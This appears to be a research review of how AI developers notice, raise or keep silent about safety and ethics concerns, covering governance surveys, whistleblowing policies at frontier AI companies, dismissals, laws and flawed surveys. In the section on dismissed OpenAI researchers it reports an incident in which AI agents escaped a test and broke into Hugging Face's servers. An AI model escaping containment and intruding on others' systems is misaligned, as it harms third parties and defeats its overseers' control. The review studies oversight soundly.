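Each participant listed possible harms from one of their own projects, using questions from a Microsoft assessment form. Everyone did the first task without any stories. For the second task, on a different type of harm, the researchers randomly gave each participant either two of the designed stories or two ordinary ones that the same language model had written from a simple instruction. The published averages imply that 16 people read the designed stories and 13 read the ordinary ones.

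| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Designed stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first task | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms listed in the second task | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.3 | 1.4 |

On the second task, people with the designed stories spent twice as long as people with the ordinary ones. The paper's introduction reports a tenfold difference, which these averages do not support. The group with the designed stories had been faster on the first task, so the tripling of their time between tasks somewhat exaggerates the effect. The difference between the groups was still large after the researchers adjusted for this.

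Time is an imperfect measure because confused people also take longer. The number of new harm categories is more informative, and the designed stories added about one per person. Some of these may have come straight from the stories, which the tool had chosen for their variety.

One participant, who worked on software that writes code, first said that the societal harms in this field were very low, and listed none in two minutes on the first task. After reading the stories, the participant accepted that such a tool could favour English and work less well for other code, and said, "I didn't know that certain things fall under RAI [responsible AI]." The participant had thought of such faults as "just tool issues". At work, someone like this might fix the fault or mention it to a colleague, but would have no reason to contact a responsible AI team.

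The experiment measured how well people identified harms, so it cannot show whether they would report more of them. The researchers contacted 25 people for a follow-up survey two months later, and nine replied. The six who had read the designed stories all described changes to their own or their team's work, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or adding safety checks before training a model. The only person who mentioned telling an organisation's responsible AI team had read the ordinary stories. Nine replies are too few to compare the two kinds of story, but they suggest that people can become better at noticing harm and still deal with it informally.

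### When policy and practice come apart

The data scientists at that organisation had colleagues whose job was to persuade them to take such concerns seriously. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25, all but four of whom worked, or had worked, mainly on responsible AI at technology companies. Many others declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

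Ali and colleagues use the sociological idea of decoupling, in which an organisation's formal policies, everyday practices and results diverge. For example, a head teacher can introduce a new teaching policy but is rarely in the classroom to see whether anyone follows it. Sometimes staff follow a policy but it makes no difference, as when a team completes an ethics assessment only after building the product.

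The interviewees mostly found their colleagues friendly and willing in principle, but ran into difficulties when ethics got in the way of a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money for work such as relabelling a dataset, and their companies judged them on launches, revenue and user numbers. One former ethics worker said that no vice-president was willing to defend the team if it held up a product. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier projects had tried.

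A director at one large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said the company was well managed, so "issues like that rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised that company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Because no step in the process required anyone to consider ethics, raising problems fell to whoever was willing to do it. An interviewee called Sam (the names are pseudonyms) said that arguing loudly for more caution was "a risky thing to do" because it was not part of the process. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before or after a launch. He would then have had to become a whistleblower, and he saw no protections for him.

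Many interviewees thought the danger was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. They pointed to Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported.

These accounts are good evidence that people doing this work felt vulnerable. They do not show how often companies retaliated, and the interviewees had an obvious reason to blame their employers for their lack of success. The study also describes companies in about 2022, before the rapid spread of generative AI made formal governance more common.

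### How common formal governance had become

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,000 organisations in 19 regions, which Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture ran in February and March 2024. The respondents were senior, from board members to directors of AI engineering, and every organisation had annual revenue of at least $500 million. About 52% of the organisations had a multidisciplinary responsible AI team, 45.5% had an AI ethics board or equivalent, and 25% had created an executive post for responsible AI.

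Reuel and colleagues gave each organisation two scores out of 100. "Organisational maturity" covers structures and processes such as risk management, training and support from leaders. "Operational maturity" covers specific safeguards on AI systems, such as testing them for different groups of users. They then sorted the scores into five levels.

| Level | Organisational maturity | Operational maturity |
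|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0% | 9.3% |
| Assessing | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Determined | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Managed | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| Optimized | 8.9% | 0.8% |

About 72% of organisations reached the top two levels for their structures, compared with 7% for their safeguards. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies may look better prepared than they are. This is plausible, but their scoring accounts for some of the gap. Organisations earned partial credit for processes they were still introducing, but no credit for a safeguard until it was fully in place. A company halfway through introducing everything could therefore score 50 or more for its structures and zero for its safeguards.

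The questionnaire had no questions about whether staff could raise concerns or whether they did. The closest item covered tracking and reporting "negative incidents", which an organisation could do using only customer complaints. An organisation could therefore reach the highest level without ever receiving a concern from a developer.

For the Ohio State University study *Responsible AI Management*, Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz surveyed data governance professionals at companies based mainly in the United States between February and July 2023. Asked whether their company's process for making judgement calls about AI ethics was "ad hoc" or "systematic", 63% chose "ad hoc". Respondents at large companies were no more likely than those at smaller ones to call the process systematic.

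The same survey found that 56% of companies had an internal committee on responsible AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% of companies had a committee and still made their judgement calls ad hoc. At such a company, a developer might know where to take a concern but not how it would be handled, because the outcome could depend on who attended the meeting. Companies also gave staff little reason to raise concerns. Only 37% provided targeted training in responsible AI, and 19% considered responsible AI when assessing employees' performance.

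These percentages are rough because the survey went to more than 35,000 people and produced only 75 usable responses. Hirsch and colleagues think companies with more developed programmes were probably more likely to reply, in which case "ad hoc" judgement was even more common than the reported 63%. The figures are also from 2023. When the consultancy PwC (2025) surveyed 310 American business leaders, 61% said responsible AI was an active part of their organisation's core operations and decisions. Executives may see more of a company's policies than its developers do, which may be one reason surveys of organisations give more favourable results than surveys of individuals.

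### How governance could bring in more concerns

None of these four studies counted the concerns practitioners escalated or compared the number before and after a company introduced a policy. Such tests are rare in this field. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. The evidence can show that a mechanism operates in some companies, but not how much difference it makes.

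Governance could probably increase escalation most simply by telling people where to report concerns, though no study here tested this. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are a very small sample, but product managers decide what gets built, so they are among the people an ethics team most needs to reach.

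Naming an owner should help too, because a concern sent to a general mailbox is easy for everyone to leave unanswered. The interviews suggest that the owner also needs authority. Ethics workers were often the obvious people to tell, but they could not make a product team change anything. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody implemented. Practitioners who see this may reasonably conclude that reporting is pointless. The lack of authority is well documented in the interviews, but its effect on later reporting is an inference.

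Mandatory reviews check for risk whether or not a practitioner raises a concern. A few of Ali's interviewees worked at companies where every product needed an impact assessment at the start. If the assessment identified a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve the product. One interviewee thought this would "catch things that might have otherwise gone through the net". Most who described such a process liked it, but they were professionally committed to ethics reviews and gave no figures on what the reviews caught.

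Timing probably also matters. Interviewees said teams were open to suggestions while a product was still an idea but resented them once a model was ready to launch. A review two days before release may therefore lead to arguments and few changes. But an early review cannot catch faults that appear only in the final tests, so a company would need both early and late reviews.

A required question could also protect the person who answers it. An engineer who volunteers that a model fails one group of users can be blamed for delaying the launch. If the release form requires results for each group, she is just filling in the form, and leaving out a result would be the risky choice. Sam's comment about the risk of arguing for caution outside the normal process is consistent with this idea, but it is still a conjecture.

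Written protections against retaliation can also look convincing before anyone has relied on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, gave xAI's framework 75% for "speak-up culture" based on its written promises, including anonymous reporting.

### How governance could keep concerns out

Formal governance can also give people reasons not to report, and the best-supported of these is paperwork. The Carnegie Mellon researchers watched staff skip sections of templates and learned of a team that completed its forms only to satisfy clients. Their experiment also supports this. They classed seven of the 29 participants as "followers", who worked at companies with compulsory assessments and took part mainly because their employer insisted. The three followers who read ordinary stories listed only superficial harms, and one asked, "Okay, is this the end of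 it?"

It is less clear that paperwork reduces escalation. A data scientist who rushes through a form might have said nothing without one. A form could reduce escalation by replacing a conversation in which the same person would have mentioned a worry, by letting a team feel that it has dealt with the matter, or by teaching staff that answering "yes" to any question creates more work. All three are plausible, but none of the studies tested them.

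Ali's interviewees had mixed feelings about checklists for similar reasons. They thought a checklist would not fix much by itself but could alert an expert, who would then talk to the team properly. On this view, a company should judge a checklist by the conversations it starts rather than by how many teams complete it.

There is some direct evidence that people have a narrow idea of what counts as a valid concern. The participant who saw bias in a coding tool as merely a tool issue had excluded a relevant fault, and changed their mind after seeing examples. It is unclear how far governance causes this narrow view. The Carnegie Mellon researchers blame media coverage, and a company's training materials could either correct the impression or reinforce it by using the same few famous cases.

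Numerical limits can narrow people's attention in a similar way. When ethics workers gave engineers software for measuring fairness, some engineers asked what score they had to reach. A clear limit makes a breach easy to report, but people may also assume that anything within it needs no discussion. The invented model for urgent patient messages passed its final test because only its overall miss rate had a limit.

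Governance can also encourage people to think someone else is responsible. Ali and colleagues found that some product teams saw ethical problems as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all the work to the ethics staff. This was escalation in a sense, but the ethics staff understood the model less well than the product teams did, so they often could not fix the problem alone.

Silence is more likely when people assume that someone else has already dealt with the risk. In Reuel's survey, 88% of organisations agreed that companies developing foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on, would be responsible for mitigating all the associated risks. The statement may have encouraged agreement, and some respondents may have been predicting how the law would develop. But the result is consistent with Gao's interviews, in which half of the interviewees expressed trust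 in suppliers. Neither study shows that an internal responsible AI team has the same effect on the developers around it, though it easily could if they come to see safety as that team's job.

These mechanisms can compound within one company. Suppose a company's AI systems develop 100 faults in a year. Its developers notice 50 of them and think 20 of those are worth reporting. They know whom to tell about 10 of the 20 and are willing to report six of those, so the company would receive six reports.

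The company then publicises its responsible AI team so well that developers know whom to tell 90% of the time. If nothing else changed, it would receive about 11 reports. But suppose the publicity also leads developers to think the team deals only with race and gender, so they consider just 20% of the faults they notice worth reporting. The company would receive about five reports, one fewer than before the publicity, while its executives' survey answers would probably show an improvement in governance.

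## What is known about concerns inside frontier AI companies

The studies so far cover software and AI work in general. Very few researchers have reached staff at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, and confidentiality agreements discourage many of these staff from talking to outsiders. The evidence about them therefore comes mostly from campaigners, journalists and the companies' own documents.

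### A survey without results so far

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, has developed a survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anyone who works at these companies may take part, including lawyers and recruiters, so a figure for all respondents would not describe AI practitioners alone.

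The core survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. AIWI lists four topics: what concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns, and what channels it has. The topics do not include what people did about a particular concern, though some questions may cover it.

AIWI takes several steps to reassure nervous employees. It asks them to use a personal device and a private network, and its software does not record their IP addresses. Every question is optional, including the one about their employer's name, and AIWI stores any contact details separately from the answers. It also promises not to compare or rank the companies, which gives respondents less reason to flatter or punish their own.

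An anonymous survey could attract pranksters or people with a grudge, so AIWI also has to check that respondents are insiders without learning who they are. It recruits through routes that give some indication of where people work, asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and watches for odd patterns in how people move through the survey. It will remove contradictory responses afterwards. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but also tells readers that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may monitor only timings that identify nobody, but a frightened employee could notice the discrepancy and close the page.

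AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be available yet.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

AIWI's *AI Companies*, a public call for firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on earlier interviews with current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies. A "large share" of the interviewees did not know about their company's internal whistleblowing system or did not understand it.

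AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how it found them, so "a large share" could mean six people or 60. The direction of any bias is also unclear. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may distrust their employer more than their colleagues do. They may also have taken more interest in the rules, in which case their colleagues could be even less likely to know them.

The interviews are more useful for explaining why people might avoid a channel. Some interviewees suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or would be a trap that made their working life harder. In an anonymous survey that AIWI also ran, one insider knew little about the company's procedures and found it uncomfortable to ask. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using official channels. This resembles the fear among Milliken's interviewees of being labelled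 troublemakers.

One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically received a notice when someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing. A company might send such notices just to track who has finished training, but they would give an employee who wanted to report their own manager good reason not to sign up.

A researcher who has never heard of the whistleblowing hotline may still raise a dangerous test result in a team meeting or with whoever approves releases. AIWI asked about the formal system, which people tend to need only when these ordinary routes have failed. Its findings suggest that some people would not know where to turn then, but they provide little evidence of how often those routes fail.

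### What employees told Axios

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers and employees feared that executives would put profits first, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

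OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow more security work.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they cannot show how many employees share these fears. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies, and people who are satisfied with their employer's safety work have less reason to speak to a reporter.

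The story also does not describe what the sources had done inside their companies. They described internal debates, so at least some people were arguing their case openly, and leaders at both companies had expressed similar worries in public. If the executives already knew about the danger, another report might not have changed much. The complaint that executives were out of touch suggests that some staff felt unable to influence them, which is closer to a sense of futility than to fear.

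Talking to a reporter is not escalation, because a reporter has no authority over the model and no duty to act, but it can still have consequences. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic after three years working there and at OpenAI, and posted a resignation letter on X. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the letter drew more than 100 million views within days and brought together three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation. An employee who saw that might reasonably conclude that a public letter achieves more than an internal form. But this letter may not be typical, because letters that nobody read did not make the news.

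### Two ratings that disagree

AIWI, an outside group, uses published documents to rate six companies on how open they are about their whistleblowing systems. All six disclose that they have a policy, but in AIWI's June 2026 table, only OpenAI had made its policy public, while Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral had not. None had published evidence of how well its system worked.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* ranks companies in nearly the opposite order. It scores what companies promise in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. For "speak-up culture", Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. The paper also says that eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower, but these five scored higher, so the number can be at most seven.

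The two ratings conflict because AIWI gives credit for publishing a whistleblowing policy, however weak, while the framework study is based on the promises in each company's framework. OpenAI scored poorly in the study because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but doesn't promise protection from retaliation, though a separate policy could contain that promise. Neither rating measures culture in Edmondson's sense, which would require asking staff whether they feel safe.

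The wording of the promises also affects which concerns they cover. Anthropic committed to letting staff anonymously report possible breaches of its framework to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the framework. It also promised to protect those who report, and to send complaints about the officer's conduct to the board. A researcher who had seen a colleague skip a required test could use this channel. One who thought the required tests were too easy would be criticising the framework rather than reporting a breach, and might have to rely on a manager's goodwill.

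The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also considers whistleblowing when it grades companies for its AI Safety Index. According to AIWI, the index concluded that unpublished policies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral made a neutral assessment extremely difficult. The institute asks the companies about whistleblowing, but outsiders can do little to check a company's answers about a policy it keeps private.

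Better evidence would come from the companies' own records. AIWI wants them to publish how many reports they receive and resolve, how many people complain of retaliation or leave after reporting, and how well staff understand and trust the system. This request is realistic, since AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published some statistics about whistleblowing cases.

The number of reports would need careful interpretation, for the reason Edmondson found in hospitals. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. Reporting may help a company fix problems before they lead to fines or lawsuits, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

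### From exit agreements to published policies

Until 2024, OpenAI had agreements that could make speaking out extremely expensive. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left the company, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it and risked losing nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

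In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws protected reports of lawbreaking, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked for an anonymous process through which staff could reach the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

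OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after the dispute, which gave staff and outsiders something to hold the company to, but critics object to who receives the reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, published in December 2025, points out that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also respond on the company's behalf. Lawyers are well placed to recognise a legal breach and keep an inquiry confidential, but if an employee later sued for retaliation, the people who took the report could be defending the company in that lawsuit.

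Anthropic was preparing to release its own policy at that time. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that he particularly welcomed the decision because neither a regulator nor a scandal appeared to have forced it. Six months later, AIWI's table still listed the policy as unpublished, so either the release had been delayed or the table was out of date. In its framework, Anthropic had already addressed the main complaint against OpenAI by promising not to impose non-disparagement terms that could stop employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns about the company.

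These changes remove some of the drawbacks of speaking up and make the rules easier to find. Their effect on how many concerns staff escalate is unknown, because neither company has published figures from before or after the changes.

### Dismissals with disputed causes

Staff also judge the risk of speaking up by what happens to colleagues. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disagreed, and Balesni wrote that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

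Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model library. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026), adds the other two researchers' accounts. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

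Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were retaliation. AI companies need rules about sensitive information because criminals and foreign governments would like to steal their secrets, and safety researchers can break those rules like anyone else. OpenAI has not publicly explained exactly what each person did, and the researchers have an interest in the explanation that reflects better on them.

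The case does show how unclear the line between an approved conversation and a breach can be. Some safety staff have to talk to outside evaluators, and those conversations could be a useful way to raise concerns that managers have dismissed. Careful staff will share less if they do not know how much they may share. A written list of what evaluators may see would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who talk to evaluators.

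The dismissals could also affect staff who were not involved. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their departure had chilled a culture of speaking freely and disagreeing openly. Their letter is some evidence that such a culture had existed. Colleagues who believe Wang's account may hesitate to report an accident of their own, much like the nurse who said people on her team got "put on trial" for mistakes, while those who believe the company's account may just take more care with documents. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI staff that could show which reaction was more common.

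Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff will notice this.

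Within weeks, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives responded to the October case by asking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Much of the wider criticism, however, comes from a small group of people. Koch founded AIWI and co-wrote both opinion pieces quoted here, so agreement between these sources is not independent confirmation.

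### What the law protects

Whistleblowers' legal protection depends heavily on whether they report a danger or a crime. Sayidali and colleagues explain that American federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Private-sector protections generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only violations of the law.

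California has gone further than most states. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects employees who report a catastrophic danger if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on older laws. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold for a catastrophic danger at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

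SB 53 also protects these employees when they report that their company has broken the act. The act requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million if they violate it. So if a company's framework promises a certain test before release and the company skips it, an employee can report a breach of the law without having to show that anyone would have died. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that companies often say they "may" do something or will do it "as appropriate", and such vague commitments are hard to violate.

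Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates on the investigation. A concern raised through this channel clearly counts as escalation, because the company has to respond. The updates could also make reporting seem less futile, if they contain more than a statement that the investigation is continuing.

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws. AIWI notes that this protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers may also go directly to a public authority. Like most American state laws, the directive is less helpful to someone who thinks a lawful decision is dangerous.

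A proposed American law would fill that gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. The act would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI companies, so it would protect employees who warned of a threat to the public or national security even if their employer had broken no law. According to LawAI, a legal research group, it would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a company's models or algorithmic secrets. The version in the defence bill also covers contractors.

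Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in to compare current law with the proposed act. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the break-in and warned a government body that the model posed a danger to the public. The proposed act, which was written for such warnings, would require only that the employee reasonably believed in the danger. It would also prevent the company from using the employment contract to force a later dispute into private arbitration.

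Legal protection can get a dismissed researcher compensation, but usually only after a long dispute. It also does not help people who do not know it exists, and AIWI's interviews suggest that many insiders are unfamiliar even with their own companies' systems for raising concerns.

### From inside the company to outside it

Frontier AI companies have produced too few public whistleblowing cases to show a typical path, so Beri and Baker (2026) looked at other industries in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew a random sample of 30 whistleblowers from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. For each case, they recorded 58 pieces of information from interviews, news reports and academic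 sources.

Half of the 30 first reported inside their organisation and half outside. By their last report, at least 25 (83%) had gone outside, so at least ten of the 15 who started inside must have moved. This matches what Vandekerckhove and Phillips found among callers to the British advice line, who turned to more independent recipients when earlier attempts failed.

Between 57% and 67% of the 30 suffered retaliation, most commonly harassment or unjust dismissal, and about half suffered damage to their careers. Beri and Baker give a range for retaliation because the sources did not always make clear whether it had occurred. The lower figure counts none of the unclear cases as retaliation, and the higher figure counts all of them.

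Fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act were about equally common deterrents in this sample, though the comparison is rough. Fear had discouraged 13 of the 18 people for whom Beri and Baker could tell either way, and doubt had discouraged 12 of 17. This fits the view that companies have to deal with both. But all 30 people in the sample reported anyway, and whatever discouraged them may differ from what keeps other people silent.

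Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small and includes only people whose reports succeeded and became well known. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, for example, probably in part because a named person makes a better news story. With so few people, the true share who first raise concerns internally could easily be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, even among famous cases.

Fame seems to particularly affect the share of whistleblowers who first raise their concerns internally. Half of these well-known whistleblowers did so. AIWI cites three-quarters for recipients of awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays for tips about financial wrongdoing. Callers to the British advice line, most of whom never became public figures, made about four in five of their attempts internally. The three groups differ in many other ways, but this pattern is what one would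 expect if concerns raised internally are less likely to end up in the news.

None of the three groups includes concerns that went no further than a manager. Suppose the staff of a frontier AI company raise 1,000 concerns in a year. Managers resolve 800, and staff drop 190 after a refusal and take the other ten to a regulator or a reporter. Two of those ten become famous. A study of the two famous cases would find that in both, managers failed to resolve the concern and staff took it outside the company. It would find the same if managers had resolved only 100 concerns and staff had dropped 890.

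## Two widely reported surveys of 2026 on staying silent about AI

Unlike famous cases, anonymous surveys can cover concerns that never became public. In 2026 the press reported two surveys with striking figures on staying silent about AI. Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm, surveyed "AI workers". Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses, surveyed executives and office staff whose companies use AI.

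### What Movchan reported and what is missing

Movchan's survey appeared in October 2026. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity, including shares they had not yet fully earned.

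Mousicos does not say how many people Movchan surveyed, how it found them, whom it counted as AI workers, or exactly how it worded its questions. Movchan's blog post may give some of these details. Without them, the 82% could be 41 people out of 50 or 820 out of 1,000, and an "AI worker" could be a researcher who trains models or a salesperson at a company with a chatbot.

Recruitment could matter even more. Movchan would probably have found more people staying silent by advertising among those worried about AI safety than by drawing names at random from company staff lists. In the same survey, 72% said they would support a pause on AI capabilities. That may be what AI workers in general now think, or the survey may have attracted the most worried among them.

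It is also unclear whether the smaller percentages are shares of all respondents or only of those who had ever stayed quiet. If the 54% is a share of all respondents, 28% had stayed quiet exactly once. If it is a share of those who had ever stayed quiet, only 44% of all respondents had done so more than once. The 42% who feared blacklisting may also be only about 34% of all respondents.

The article's headline, "82% of AI Workers Stay Quiet on Safety", overstates the survey's findings in two ways. The survey also covered concerns about capability, which may have nothing to do with safety, as when an engineer says nothing while a colleague exaggerates a product's abilities to the sales team. "Stay quiet" also describes a habit, but Movchan asked whether people had ever kept a concern to themselves.

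### Staying silent once and usually staying silent

The 82% includes people who have stayed quiet only once as well as people who always do. The survey also seems to have set no time limit, so that occasion could have been last week or in a job ten years ago.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each person had *n* concerns that they could have raised in a meeting, and stayed quiet about each one with probability *s*. The share of people who stayed quiet at least once is then

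1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

Setting this to 82% and solving for *s* gives the share of concerns people would have to keep quiet about to produce Movchan's result.

| Concerns per person | Share of concerns kept quiet |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 50 | 3% |

If everyone had 20 concerns and raised 92% of them in meetings, the survey would still find that 82% had stayed quiet at least once. About 50% would have stayed quiet more than once, close to the 54% that Movchan reported.

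People vary more than this calculation assumes, both in how many concerns they have and in how timid they are. AI workers may also have only a few serious concerns each and keep most of them to themselves. The survey results are consistent with either a mostly outspoken workforce or a mostly silent one, so they do not show that 82% of concerns go unraised.

Olson's survey came closer to measuring who usually stays silent. Among respondents who had reported an ethical issue, 19% rarely or never gave senior colleagues their views. Both this figure and the 82% could be true of the same workforce, since a developer who usually speaks up may still remember one launch meeting when she didn't dare.

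The 82% also does not show that AI companies are unusually bad places to speak up. Milliken and colleagues interviewed employees, mostly in other fields, and 85% had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue. The questions differed and both samples have problems, but one would expect a high figure from almost any group of employees asked whether this had ever happened.

### A reason built into the question

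As reported, Movchan's question combined staying quiet with one reason for it, that speaking felt professionally risky. People who stayed quiet for another reason have no good answer. Perhaps their team was already fixing the problem, or they had raised it twice before and nobody had listened. The total could therefore understate silence if they answered "no" because they weren't afraid, or overstate fear if they answered "yes" because they did stay quiet.

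The first question's wording also affects answers to the follow-up. People who have just agreed that speaking felt risky will naturally describe a risk when asked why they stayed silent. Their answers therefore cannot show whether more people stay silent out of fear or because they think speaking up is futile. Blacklisting and lost equity may well be the risks that worry AI workers most, and lost equity fits what happened to Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI.

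Someone who stays quiet in a meeting may still report the concern afterwards. Suppose a director shows a slide in a release meeting that leaves out a model's failures in Spanish. A tester notices and says nothing, but that afternoon she files an incident report that the release manager has to answer. She has escalated her concern, yet she could truthfully answer "yes" to Movchan's question, as could a colleague who noticed the omission and told nobody.

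The survey does not show how common the tester's behaviour is, but there is reason to think many people do something similar. Detert and Edmondson identified a belief among employees that they should not embarrass their boss in front of others, and a private message afterwards avoids that. But if the meeting approves the release before anyone reads the report, the concern comes too late to inform that decision.

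Despite these problems, the survey may still be informative. If Movchan's respondents do build AI systems and are not an unusual group, most of them have felt at least once that a concern was too dangerous to mention in front of colleagues. A company should want to know that about its staff, even if they raise nearly all their other concerns.

### Movchan's interest in the result

Public relations agencies get press coverage for their clients, and a startling statistic can get an agency coverage of its own. Many respondents also said they would leave for a company with a more honest public position. That finding serves the interests of a firm that advises technology companies on their public image, but it may still be true.

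Movchan had also recently misled journalists by sending them pitches from invented publicists, as Harrison Dupré reported in July 2026 in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*. The headshot of one, "June Barton", still had a face-generating website's watermark. *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026), a summary by PRSA, the American public relations professionals' association, reports that the agency's founder, Nadya Movchan, confirmed that 15 of the names were fabricated. Clients said they had not known.

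Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) reports the founder's explanation that the agency had a problem with its email domain and bought replacement mailboxes, which came with names and pictures, for temporary use. She said this happened "a few months ago", but journalists found such pitches from 2025. She promised it would not happen again. The Tech.eu writer had received plenty of legitimate pitches from the agency over the years, some of which led to interviews with real founders.

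None of this shows that Movchan invented or altered any survey answers, but it makes it harder to trust whoever did a survey when readers cannot check how it was done. Publishing the questionnaire, the number of respondents and the recruitment method would help more than any assurance from the agency.

### What Writer's survey found

Writer's survey is much better documented. Writer (2026) and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 2,400 people between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. Half were top executives and half were other employees, who qualified only if they used generative AI at work. Their organisations had at least 100 staff and spanned nearly 30 industries.

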